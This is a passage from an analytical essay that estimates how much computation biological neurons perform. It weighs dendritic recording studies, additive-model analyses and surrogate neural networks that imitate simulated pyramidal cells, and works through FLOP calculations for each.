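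Between spikes, the dendrites' voltage varied over a range about five to seven times the height of a spike, and the spike rate rose with this voltage along an S-shaped curve. The curve resembles the local rule g in the formula for a branched neuron. In the parietal cortex, which helps to plan movement, 10 of 24 dendrites fired at rates that depended on how the rat was moving, compared with 146 of 245 pyramidal cell bodies. The cell bodies' activity best matched movements about 140 ms in the future, while the dendrites showed no significant lead. Moore and colleagues suggest from this that a neuron turns information about the present into a prediction. But the 95 per cent interval for the ten dendrites runs from 310 ms ahead to 240 ms behind, which includes the cell bodies' 140 ms lead.

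### From spike rates to computing capacity

Mayank Mehta, the study's senior author, argued in UCLA Health's *Brain is 10 times more active than previously measured, UCLA researchers find* that these results could mean the brain has more than 100 times the computational capacity previously thought. He reasoned that dendrites produce many spikes and have nearly 100 times the volume of cell bodies.

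A dendrite's volume is a poor guide to the number of operations it performs, since a thicker dendrite doesn't necessarily compute more. Dendritic spikes don't cross synapses to other neurons, so they don't increase the number of synaptic events. If each of 10¹¹ neurons had 100 subunits, all spiking independently 12.8 times per second, there would be 1.3 × 10¹⁴ dendritic spikes per second, which is within the baseline range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. At 11 FLOPs each, these spikes would take 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

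A program may also have to update subunits that don't spike. Recalculating every subunit each millisecond takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly 100 times the figure for point neurons. That ratio comes from the assumed number of subunits and would be the same if they never spiked. The rat recordings are evidence that some local rule operates in normal behaviour, but they don't show how many independent subunits a neuron has, since each recording came from one place in a neuron.

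Mehta also stressed that dendrites are partly analogue, since their voltage varies continuously. This adds little to a FLOP count, because a program can store a graded voltage as a single number, and the allowance for each subunit already includes calculating that number.

### Branches that represent a new place first

*Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, published in *Science* in July 2026 by Attila Losonczy's group, with Asako Noguchi and Satoshi Terada as first authors, reports recordings from the dendrites and cell bodies of the same neurons. According to the abstract that accompanies the data, the group used fast three-dimensional voltage imaging, in which fluorescent molecules change brightness with the membrane's voltage. CA3 is a region of the hippocampus where many pyramidal neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a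 particular location. The mice moved through a virtual environment and received water at certain points.

UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026) reports that activity in some dendritic branches stopped matching activity in the cell body when the task changed. Mesa's *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (2026) adds that this depended on the branch's distance from the cell body.

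| Situation | Cell body and nearby dendrites | Distant dendrites |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar environment | Activity generally matches | Activity generally matches |
| Reward moved | Adjust quickly | Some keep the earlier pattern |
| New environment | Adopt the new pattern later | Some adopt the new pattern first |

Dendrites that had been active together during navigation stayed coordinated during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of synchronised activity during rest and sleep.

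The public archive holds one experiment from each of three mice. Neither the abstract nor the university's account gives the number of cells in the study, the share of branches that diverged, or the size of the differences. The results show that activity in branches can diverge from activity in the cell body during learning, but without these figures they give no basis for estimating how many independent units a CA3 neuron contains.

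A branch's activity can also change earlier than the cell body's without the branch performing any nonlinear operation. Suppose a neuron simply adds the inputs from 100 equal branches, and a new environment changes the input to five of them. The voltage in those five changes at once, but the effect on the total at the cell body may be too small to make the cell fire. If the synapses on those branches later strengthen, the cell body begins to represent the new place too. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist whom Mesa interviewed, also points out that CA3 neurons connect densely to one another, so a branch's apparently independent signal may come from the surrounding network.

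The result has clearer implications for learning. Mesa reports unpublished simulations by Eilif Muller's team, in which synapses near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with spikes to strengthen. Distant synapses strengthened without any spike from the cell body if enough of them were active at once. A program using this rule would need the local voltage to set the weights, even when that voltage never made the cell fire. If the program already calculates each subunit's voltage, it can reuse that value for learning with little extra computation.

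### The claim of first direct evidence

Halilovic, in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* (2026), calls the CA3 study the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body. Mesa makes a similar claim. Earlier work contradicts this unless "direct" is defined quite narrowly.

*Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?* reviews several earlier recordings from living mice. In one, touching the hindlimb of awake mice triggered self-amplifying events in the upper dendrites of layer 5 neurons. In another, visual stimuli triggered NMDA spikes in the dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in the visual cortex of awake and lightly anaesthetised mice. These spikes helped make the neurons selective for the orientation of what the animal saw. The rat recordings by Moore and colleagues followed in 2017. Voigts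 and Harnett (2020) reported that dendrites and cell bodies in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, encode space differently from each other while mice move.

Yiota Poirazi, a dendrite researcher outside the team, described the study to Mesa more precisely, as the first to use voltage imaging to show how dendrites can influence navigation. Following voltage in one neuron's branches and cell body while an animal learns is a substantial technical advance. The headline's claim about underestimated computing power has less support, because the study did not measure how much computation the branches perform.

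### Silencing dendrites during a decision

Recordings alone cannot show whether a dendrite's signal affects the cell body. Xu Ninglong's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested this by suppressing dendrites during a task, in a study that *Science* published online on 16 October 2026. Taiyuan News's *新研究发现单个神经元即可完成高级认知计算* ("New study finds that a single neuron can perform high-level cognitive computation") reports that mice had to classify sounds as high or low. The boundary between the two categories changed without warning, and the mice had to infer the new one from whether they received a reward.

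The group imaged the cell bodies and apical dendrites (the long upper branches) of the same pyramidal neurons. The apical dendrites carried a signal about the inferred rule, while the cell bodies carried information about the sound. The group reports that the neuron combines the two nonlinearly to produce a choice signal. When the group silenced the dendrites using light-sensitive proteins, the choice signal at the cell body became markedly weaker. The account does not include the number of mice or neurons, or the size of the reduction.

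The silencing is good evidence that apical dendrites contribute to the choice signal, but weaker evidence that they compute the rule. The higher brain areas that send feedback to the tuft could compute the rule, and silencing dendrites that only relayed the result would also weaken the choice signal.

The task also does not require a nonlinear dendrite. Let low, middle and high sounds have the values −1, 0 and 1, and let the rule signal be 0.5 when the boundary is low and −0.5 when it is high. A point neuron can add the two numbers and choose "high" if the total is above zero. It then classifies the middle sound as high under one rule and low under the other, and the outer two sounds correctly under both. A task that reversed the response to every sound would require exclusive-or, which a point neuron cannot compute by adding its inputs and applying a threshold. Real neurons may still combine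 the signals nonlinearly in the original task, as the group reports.

In the same article, which Taiyuan News republished from *Science and Technology Daily*, Xu said that one dendritic "supercomputer" could do the work of several networked computers. Dong (2026), reporting for the news agency Xinhua in *科研人员发现单个神经元也能执行“智能计算”*, makes the more modest claim that dendrites complete key steps of a cognitive computation. The experiment fits this claim better, because combining a rule with a sound takes only a few FLOPs, and inferring the rule may happen elsewhere.

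### Dendrites that follow the cell body

Other recordings suggest that dendrites and cell bodies usually act together. According to the review *The dendritic engram*, most calcium-imaging studies have found their activity highly correlated during behaviour. O'Hare (2022) found that in CA1, the hippocampal region next to CA3, the basal dendrites of place cells had almost the same preferred locations as the cell body, while the apical dendrites matched less closely. Deleting a gene in single neurons increased calcium release from stores inside the cell and made the apical dendrites match better, so coupling depends on the cell's chemistry as well as its shape.

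Calcium imaging can exaggerate this coupling. A spike from the cell body travels back into the dendrites and lets calcium in, so the whole cell may brighten even if its branches processed their inputs separately. Calcium signals also miss small voltage changes. *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* gives the example of inhibition, which can lower a branch's voltage and block its inputs without leaving a calcium signal.

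Voltage imaging avoids these problems but needs strong light, which bleaches the fluorescent molecules and limits how long a recording can last. It also requires imaging several parts of the cell at once. Wong Campos (2026) split the light between two cameras focused at different depths, one for the cell body and one for the apical dendrites.

Even voltage imaging can show strong coupling between dendrites and the cell body. In CA1 neurons of mice navigating a virtual environment, two or three electrical compartments account for most of the voltage changes across the cell, and fast dendritic spikes almost always start from spikes that have travelled back from the cell body. If three compartments were enough for every neuron, and each took 11 FLOPs per step at 1,000 steps per second, the estimate for dendrites would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 per cent of the estimate with 100 subunits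 per neuron.

That conflicts with the rat recordings, because a dendrite whose spikes nearly all come from the cell body cannot spike six times as often as the cell body. The rats' electrodes were in the cortex, so a difference in brain region may explain part of the conflict. The electrodes may also have recorded from thin, distant branches that behave differently from the rest of the cell. Estimates of three and 100 compartments both remain possible for cortical neurons until someone records such branches and their own cell bodies together in the same region.

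### Predicting one neuron from many others

Another approach is to ignore the dendrites and ask how well a simple rule predicts the cell's output. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, applied this approach to existing recordings of large groups of neurons. Each recording consists of short time bins, in which every neuron is either active (1) or silent (0). For a chosen neuron y and a set of other neurons x₁ … xₙ, the model gives the probability that y is active as

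P(y = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

This is a point neuron with a smooth threshold. Each input adds a fixed amount to z, regardless of the other inputs. Lynn derived the formula by requiring the model to match how often y is active, and how often it is active together with each input, while otherwise being as random as possible, so the formula was not chosen for its resemblance to artificial neurons.

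The model's score is the percentage by which the inputs reduce entropy, the uncertainty about whether y is active in a given bin. A neuron that is active in 10 per cent of bins has an entropy of 0.47 bits per bin. If the inputs reduced this to 0.047 bits, the model would explain 90 per cent. The model scores 100 per cent for a neuron that computes AND without errors. It scores zero for one that computes exclusive-or on two random, independent inputs, because neither input alone gives any information about the output.

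Lynn added inputs one at a time, always choosing the neuron that most reduced the uncertainty. The process stopped when the model could predict how often y was active together with every remaining neuron, to within experimental error.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Length of time bin | Inputs used (median) | Entropy explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 33 ms | 214 | Over 90% |
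| Mouse visual cortex, viewing images | 11,445 | 667 ms | 108 | 91% |
| Worm *C. elegans* | 128 | 588 ms | 5 | 62% |
| Salamander retina | 160 | 20 ms | 100 | About 30% |

In the hippocampus, the models also predicted 99.85 per cent of the three-neuron activity patterns that Lynn tested, although they were fitted only to pairs. Models with randomly chosen inputs did much worse. So an additive formula can summarise most of the variation in these recordings, and most of the apparent interactions between neurons follow from simpler relationships.

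Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) goes further and describes most neurons as operating entirely like on-off switches. But the inputs in the model are recorded cells, not identified synapses. Lynn chose them because they predicted the output, and acknowledges that the weights may reflect unrecorded neurons that influence both the input and output cells. If neuron A drives both B and C, then B can help predict C without a synapse between them. The model also compares activity in the same time bin, so a cell that receives signals from the output neuron can count as one of that neuron's inputs. A high score is therefore evidence that a neuron's activity can be predicted from its neighbours, but much weaker evidence about how the neuron combines signals from its synapses.

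The worm recording comes closest to including every true input, because it covers nearly the whole brain. Its score is the lowest of the three calcium recordings, but this is hard to interpret because the worm models used very few inputs, and Lynn's checks suggest that they could have used more without fitting noise. The retinal score is low because the recorded cells get most of their information from light receptors, which the electrodes did not record.

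The time bins are another limitation. In the slice experiments by Polsky, Mel and Schiller, the extra response to two inputs on one branch weakened when they were more than 15 to 25 ms apart. A 667 ms bin in the visual cortex data treats inputs half a second apart as simultaneous. Lynn tested the effect of time resolution by keeping a random fraction of the hippocampal samples, which did not change the scores. Each remaining sample still covered 33 ms, so the test could not reveal interactions on a finer timescale.

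Lynn also checked for overfitting by training the models on a random 90 per cent of the samples and testing them on the rest. In this test, the models began to overfit only when they had more inputs than Lynn's stopping rule allowed. But the test may be too easy, because calcium signals change slowly and many test samples were recorded just before or after training samples. Testing on a separate block of time would be stricter.

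### How an interactive neuron can look additive

Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, replies that a neuron can appear additive because of how coarsely someone measures it. The title refers to the length of a coastline, which increases with the precision of the ruler. Dehghani gives the example of a neuron with two branches and three on-or-off inputs on each. Its probability of firing is

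P = 0.06 + 0.40(x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆).

The neuron has a 6 per cent chance of firing at baseline, 46 per cent when all three inputs on one branch are active, and 86 per cent when all six are. Two active inputs on a branch have no effect unless the third is also active. Dehghani then calculates what an observer could learn about the neuron's firing from three kinds of measurement, assuming that each input is independently active half the time.

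| Measurement | Information about firing | Share an additive model captures | Share of total entropy it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six inputs | 0.157 bits | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| Number active on each branch, with 3 counted as 2 | 0.029 bits | 96.1% | 4.3% |
| Average of the two branch values | 0.024 bits | 100% | 3.7% |

The branch measurement cannot distinguish two active inputs from three, and that difference determines whether the branch responds. Most of the information disappears, and nearly all of what remains fits an additive model. The final 100 per cent is guaranteed, because a single measured variable has no other variable to interact with. Coarser measurement does not always improve the fit. With a stricter linear model, giving the branches weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of averaging them equally reduces the captured share from 98.9 to 78.4 per cent.

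The example does not explain Lynn's result. Lynn's percentages correspond to the last column of the table, where the values fall as the measurement becomes coarser, but Lynn found values above 90 per cent in mice. Dehghani acknowledges this and says the example is not a model of those recordings.

Another of Dehghani's examples fits the mouse results better. A neuron follows a rule 97 per cent of the time, firing if two inputs match and staying silent if they differ. Each input alone gives no information, so an additive model using both explains none of the entropy. An additive model using a single variable for whether the inputs match explains 82 per cent, and the figure would be close to 100 if the neuron were more reliable. In a brain, another recorded neuron could supply such a variable because it has already processed similar inputs. Lynn's method would select that neuron as a good predictor,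 and the interaction would no longer be visible.

Dehghani also points out that if recorded neurons explain, say, 90 per cent of a cell's entropy, no hidden variable, including the voltage of every branch, can improve the prediction by more than the remaining 10 per cent. This limit applies only to the same output, in the same time bins, while the animal does the same things. It does not cover the exact timing of spikes within a bin, or experiments that activate unusual combinations of inputs.

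Such combinations matter because some occur much more often than others in natural activity. Dehghani describes an analysis of hippocampal recordings that changed how much each input pattern counted in the fit, but not how each neuron responded to it. With patterns weighted by their natural frequencies, single inputs accounted for a median of 75 per cent of the model's explanatory power. With balanced weight for common and rare patterns, the figure fell to 46 per cent. Much of the apparent simplicity therefore came from which patterns occurred. Someone estimating the brain's compute might reasonably ignore interactions that almost never arise, but only after checking that they are unimportant for the brain's tasks.

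A more practical limitation for estimates of compute is that Lynn's models predict one neuron from the activity of others at the same moment, which is possible when a recording already contains that activity. A program that replaces the brain has to generate the activity of every neuron from signals that arrived earlier. Lynn found that the models predicted over 99 per cent of the delayed correlations tested in the hippocampus, but predicting correlations is easier than running the whole network forward in time.

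Dehghani proposes measuring how much branch-level signals improve the prediction of a fixed output, then inhibiting particular branches or changing which inputs arrive together to see whether the simple model still works. Also recording the neuron's actual synaptic inputs would separate its own processing from information that its neighbours happen to share.

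## Simulated neurons imitated by artificial neural networks

Experimenters cannot yet record all of a neuron's synaptic inputs together with its output, but a simulation provides both. A detailed neuron model divides the cell into hundreds of compartments, each with its own channels and voltage, and calculates the currents between them at every time-step. Researchers send random spikes into the model, record the resulting voltage and spikes, and train artificial networks to predict the output from the input. The computation needed to run the smallest successful network is enough to reproduce the cell's behaviour.

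This figure is an upper bound on the compute needed, because a smaller, untested network may work as well. It also depends on how accurate the predictions must be and whether the detailed model is right. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, does not think it obvious that such models capture what a neuron does.

### One layer, two layers and two compartments

In *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network*, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus and predicted its firing rate with two formulas. One treated the cell as a point neuron, with a single layer, and the other had two layers, with an S-shaped function for each branch. The one-layer formula already explained 82 per cent of the variance in firing rate. The two-layer formula explained 94 per cent, so treating the branches separately accounted for two-thirds of the variance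 that the one-layer formula left unexplained.

Carlsmith cites Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018), who predicted the voltage of a simulated layer 2/3 pyramidal cell receiving input like that in a living brain. Adding the inputs linearly and applying a single nonlinear rule to the total gave more than 90 per cent accuracy. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 82 per cent, because the cells, inputs and predicted quantities differed.

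Simple models have also predicted the spikes of real neurons with some success. In a review that Carlsmith lists, Naud and Gerstner report that such models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells in slices. But the experimenters had injected current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. In 2014, Naud and colleagues injected current into both the cell body and the upper dendrite of layer 5 cells. A model with two compartments scored 72 per cent, after adjustment for the cells' own variation between trials. The best score with current at the cell body alone was 76 per cent. Current injected at two sites does not reproduce the input from thousands of synapses, so these experiments leave open how much detail a model needs about the thin branches.

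These models take little arithmetic. An integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron whose voltage decays between inputs and resets after a spike. According to figures that Carlsmith takes from Izhikevich, it needs 5 to 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the ion channels in one compartment, needs about 1,200.

### Predicting every spike to the millisecond

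In a 2021 study, Beniaguev, Segev and London set a stricter target by requiring their networks to predict whether a simulated neuron would fire in each millisecond. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints the study.

They scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Because spikes are rare, a network with a high AUC can still score several silent milliseconds above a spike. If a neuron fires once per second, an AUC of 0.991 means that, on average, about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds score higher than the one with the spike.

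The team first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate it, and the network's weights decayed exponentially for earlier inputs, as the neuron's voltage does. This showed that the method can find a small network when the neuron is simple.

The main target was a detailed model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell with 12 kinds of ion channel. It received 1,278 inputs, one excitatory and one inhibitory on each short segment of dendrite. The training data covered more than 200 hours of simulated activity. The team tried many fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, but none fit well. A temporal convolutional network worked better. Each of its layers applies the same weights to successive short windows of the previous layer's output, so deeper layers can use more of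 the past. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each, using the last 153 ms of input, closely matched the simulated neuron.

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell and raised the rate of the remaining excitatory input to keep the cell's firing rate the same. A network with one hidden layer was then enough to imitate the cell.

| Simulated neuron | Network | Input history | AUC | Voltage variance explained |
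|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.9973 | 79.8% |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA currents | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 | 95.0% |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA currents | 7 layers of 128 channels | 153 ms | 0.9911 | 94.6% |

To check that this result did not depend on one network design, they trained 137 networks of different sizes and set a passing AUC of 0.9910. When the simulated cell had NMDA currents, only networks with five to eight layers passed. The cell kept its other voltage-sensitive channels when the NMDA currents were removed, so those channels alone did not create the need for depth. This agrees with the tissue experiments in which blocking NMDA receptors removed most of the extra response to neighbouring inputs. Removing the currents from the simulation also nearly silenced the tuft at the top of the cell, whose inputs then had almost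 no weight in the network's predictions.

The network was trained on random inputs spread over the whole cell, so it might have failed on the clustered inputs that set off dendritic spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues tested this with inputs confined to parts of the dendritic tree, inputs that rose and fell together, and inputs without inhibition. The seven-layer network still followed the simulated cell closely without retraining, and deeper networks handled the new patterns better than shallow ones. The fit therefore extends beyond the kind of input used in training, though nobody knows how closely any of these patterns resemble natural ones.

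### Depth and arithmetic

The number of layers is a poor guide to compute. Removing the NMDA currents cut the number of layers from seven to one but reduced compute by only about 30 per cent. The seven-layer network has about 10 million weights. The one-layer network has about 7 million, since each of its 128 units takes 1,278 inputs over 43 ms. At two FLOPs per weight, the networks require 20 million and 14 million FLOPs per simulated millisecond.

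The integrate-and-fire test shows how loose such bounds can be. Its network has 8,000 weights and uses 16,000 FLOPs per millisecond to imitate a neuron that takes 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond to simulate directly. The network uses more because networks of this kind store nothing between steps, so it has to process 80 ms of input again at every step. An integrate-and-fire neuron stores its recent history in one voltage. A program could avoid much of the first layer's work by skipping inputs with no spike, but it would still have to compute the later layers.

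Counting units, by contrast, understates the computation. The title of a forum discussion, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, gives roughly the right number of units, since the network has seven layers of 128, or 896. But those units average more than 11,000 weights each, so the network needs about a hundred times as much arithmetic as a thousand units with a hundred weights each.

The seven-layer network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation. Beniaguev and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's leaving out processes that don't affect the spikes, and partly to graphics chips. A rough count suggests that the chips account for most of the speedup. If each of the simulation's 639 compartments takes as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley model, the simulation would take about 770,000 FLOPs per millisecond. Extra channels and finer time-steps might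 raise this tenfold, to about 8 million, which is still below the network's 20 million. The network's size is therefore not evidence that the neuron needs that much arithmetic.

### The same neuron with 5,329 parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same simulated cell using a network that keeps a record of its past. Their ELM neuron has a set of memory units, each with its own time constant τ. At every step, a small network reads the recent input and the current memories and proposes a change Δm to each memory, which then follows

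m_new = κ·m_old + λ(1 − κ)·Δm, with κ = e^(−Δt/τ).

Here Δt is the 1 ms time step, and λ is a constant that allows faster changes. The prediction is a weighted sum of the memories.

A later version, the Branch-ELM, groups neighbouring synapses into branches and sums the weighted inputs on each. The small network then takes only the branch totals as input, which removes most of its weights.

| Model | Parameters | AUC |
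|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | About 10 million | 0.991 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | About 0.991 |
| ELM | 53,000 | About 0.991 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM reported | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Linear ELM with one memory unit | 1,286 | 0.9255 |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.9117 |

The smallest Branch-ELM has 45 branches of 65 synapses, 15 memory units and a hidden layer of 30 units. Its branches overlap, so each of the 1,278 inputs reaches two or three of them. All its synapses share a time constant of 5 ms, so a program can keep one decaying total per branch. The count below assumes ten FLOPs for each function that involves an exponential.

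| Step, every millisecond | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Decay the 45 branch totals | 45 |
| Feed 45 branch totals and 15 memories to 30 hidden units | 3,600 |
| Feed 30 hidden units to 15 proposed changes | 900 |
| Apply the output rules of both layers | 180 |
| Update the 15 memories | 45 |
| Predict whether the cell fires | 40 |
| **Total** | **4,810** |

Each arriving spike takes two or three further additions. The whole neuron therefore needs about 4.8 million FLOP/s, some 4,000 times less than the convolutional network. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons would take 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at this rate, compared with 2 × 10²¹ using the convolutional network. The 4.8 million FLOP/s per neuron is also only about four times the 1.1 million that 100 dendritic subunits would need at 11 FLOPs each per millisecond. Layer 5 pyramidal cells are among the largest neurons in the cortex, so the average neuron should need less.

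Spieler and colleagues also removed parts of the ELM to see which ones mattered. Accurate prediction needed between 10 and 20 memory units, and time constants of around 25 ms were the most useful. Accuracy fell significantly without the hidden layer. Imitating the simulated neuron thus requires some nonlinear mixing of its inputs and several memory units, but not five to eight layers, a requirement that came from using a type of network without memory.

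The smallest Branch-ELM only sums the weighted inputs on each branch, and Spieler and colleagues take its accuracy as support for nearly linear summation within dendritic branches. In a separate test, adding a nonlinear rule to each branch made the predictions slightly worse. Neither result is strong evidence for linear summation, because the hidden layer can respond nonlinearly to any combination of branch totals, and random input spread over the whole cell seldom produces the tight clusters of input that trigger local spikes.

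### How accurate a copy needs to be

The case for estimating more compute per neuron than a point neuron model needs rests on the gap between AUCs of about 0.92 for the linear one-memory model and 0.99 for the Branch-ELM. For a neuron that fires once per second, the linear model ranks roughly 75 silent milliseconds above a spike on average, while the Branch-ELM ranks eight or nine above it. The integrate-and-fire score is less informative because Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted version never reached its firing threshold.

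The linear model predicted voltage better than spike timing. Its typical error was 1.60 mV, which is equivalent to explaining about 73 per cent of the variance on the scale of the 2021 study. A single running total with no branches can therefore follow much of the voltage at the cell body, while missing the exact timing of many spikes. *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network* had an easier target than exact spike timing, since it predicted average firing rates. So did *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network* (2023), which trained a two-layer network on the voltages of three detailed models.

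Whether the brain needs spike timing is an open question. Carlsmith guesses that spike rates are enough in many contexts but not all, and notes that the brain tolerates noise that shifts individual spikes. A pass mark of 0.991 may therefore require more precision than the brain uses. But a network can also score highly and still fail seriously, which Carlsmith compares to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

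### Human and rat neurons compared

In July 2026, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues published a comparison of human and rat neurons in *PNAS*. They kept the surrogate network fixed and measured how badly it imitated the neurons, instead of searching for the smallest network that imitated them well enough. They used digital reconstructions of 24 pyramidal cells from several layers of the cortex, 12 from each species, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*.

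The data release, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, gives the formula for their Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The denominator equals 2. The test data averaged exactly one output spike per second, so 1000 × (1 − AUC) is approximately the number of silent milliseconds per second that rank above a spike. An index of 0 corresponds to one such millisecond and an index of 1 to 100.

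| | Rat cells | Human cells |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the index | 0.19–0.25 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Silent milliseconds per second that outrank a spike | 2.4–3.2 | 4.3–7.2 |

The network made about twice as many ranking errors on human cells as on rat cells, with no overlap between the two groups. An earlier version of the paper, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the density and nonlinearity of the NMDA receptors. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) shows that deeper networks did better on layer 2/3 cells of both species, but that the human cell remained harder to imitate at each depth.

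Some of the variation comes from training. The team trained three networks on each cell and reported the lowest index of the three. For one rat layer 5 cell, the indices were 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31, and 0.31 equals the lowest score for a human cell. The gap between the averages is too large for this variation to explain, but small differences between individual cells mean little.

The model names in the release also indicate that the dendrites are passive, meaning they have no voltage-sensitive channels of their own. The comparison therefore leaves out the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded in human dendrites, and the nonlinearity comes from NMDA receptors. This means the result depends on how strong those receptors are in human cells. The slice experiments give some reason to doubt it, because human cells showed NMDA-dependent nonlinear responses less often than mouse cells.

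The index does not imply a higher compute estimate for human neurons. Every cell's network had three layers of 128 channels, so the arithmetic was the same for both species. All 24 cells scored above 0.992 with a network of this size, which would have met the pass mark of the 2021 study. The test data and the dendrites differed between the studies, but nothing here suggests that imitating a human cell takes many times more operations.

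An older measure, proposed in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, is easier to connect to compute. It counts the NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without them affecting one another. Shapira and colleagues put this at about 25 for a human layer 2/3 cell and 14 for a rat one. At 11 FLOPs per subunit, 25 subunits would take 275 FLOPs per millisecond, a quarter of the allowance for 100 subunits. The count is a lower bound. Branches active at different times interfere less, so the number of subunits could approach the number of branches.

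### From hard to imitate to able to compute

Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) presented the surrogate-network study as a way to find out how much more complex biological neurons are than artificial ones. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026), a press release on the human–rat comparison, suggests building AI from units that are "computationally deep and powerful" like biological neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues wrote more cautiously that network size could serve as an index of computational power "under certain assumptions".

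One of those assumptions is that the neuron's complicated behaviour is useful. Otherwise, a neuron could be like Carlsmith's hurricane, which is hard to simulate but of no use as a computer. Even a cell that fired at random would have a high Functional Complexity Index. No network could predict its firing with an AUC above 0.5, so it would score 1.35, three times as much as the highest-scoring human neuron, without computing anything. The simulated neurons are not random, but parts of their response could be equally useless to the cells that receive it.

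A participant in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* argues that the useful function of a neuron is always simpler than the neuron itself, citing dendrites that compute a few ANDs and ORs. That seems plausible as a general rule, since evolution had to build the function out of messy parts. But the argument doesn't establish how much simpler the function is, and an estimate of compute depends on that.

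A neuron that takes seven layers to imitate can't learn everything that a seven-layer network can, which is another reason for caution. Training can adjust every layer of an artificial network, but according to Beniaguev and colleagues, learning in a neuron mainly changes the synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the surrogate network. The cell's shape and ion channels largely fix what the other layers represent, although some experiments suggest that dendritic branches can change their own excitability.

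### Training a simulated neuron to perform tasks

One can test a neuron's useful capacity directly by giving it a task. *What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint, does this with a detailed model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell, using a method called TwinProp. The method starts with a surrogate network, or "digital twin", that imitates the cell with millisecond precision. Backpropagation through the twin shows how a small change in each synapse's strength or position would alter the cell's output. An optimiser can then adjust the synapses step by step until the detailed model performs the task. Beniaguev had proposed this approach in the thesis, which also described a first attempt to make a simulated neuron compute exclusive-or.

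The trained neuron classified naturalistic images and sounds, and solved exclusive-or, random Boolean functions and 10-bit parity. The baselines were a perceptron (a point neuron with no memory of earlier inputs) and an integrate-and-fire neuron. The preprint's abstract describes the neuron's accuracy on images and sounds as "remarkably high" and significantly better than the baselines, but gives no percentages, so the size of the advantage on these tasks, the most lifelike of the set, is unclear.

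Parity is easier to assess because the baseline can be calculated. The task is to decide whether an odd number of ten on-or-off inputs are active. A weighted sum with a threshold can classify at most 638 of the 1,024 possible patterns correctly, or 62 per cent. One way to reach that score is to answer "odd" whenever at least five inputs are active. A neuron that solves the task must therefore combine its inputs nonlinearly.

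The preprint also reports that harder tasks involved nonlinear events in more of the dendrites. Removing the NMDA and other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or collapsing the branches, markedly reduced performance. This is the best available answer to the hurricane objection. An optimiser can set up this simulated neuron to classify sounds, which nobody can do with a hurricane, and the features that make the neuron hard to imitate help it succeed.

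The answer is incomplete because the optimiser works from outside the cell. It uses the right answers, the surrogate network and the effect of every synapse on the output, none of which are available to a real synapse. It also chooses where on the dendrites each input goes. The thesis cites anatomical work in which about ten other axons passed within reach of each spine, so a real neuron could in principle also find better positions by forming and removing connections. But this slow search among passing axons is much weaker than calculating the best place for every input.

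Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, trained simulated pyramidal neurons using a rule closer to what a brain might use, which they derived from the physics of current flow in dendrites. Single neurons learned computations that usually require a network by adjusting only the strengths of their synapses. This makes it less likely that TwinProp's results depend entirely on its unrealistic optimiser, though the neurons were again simulated and the researchers again chose the tasks.

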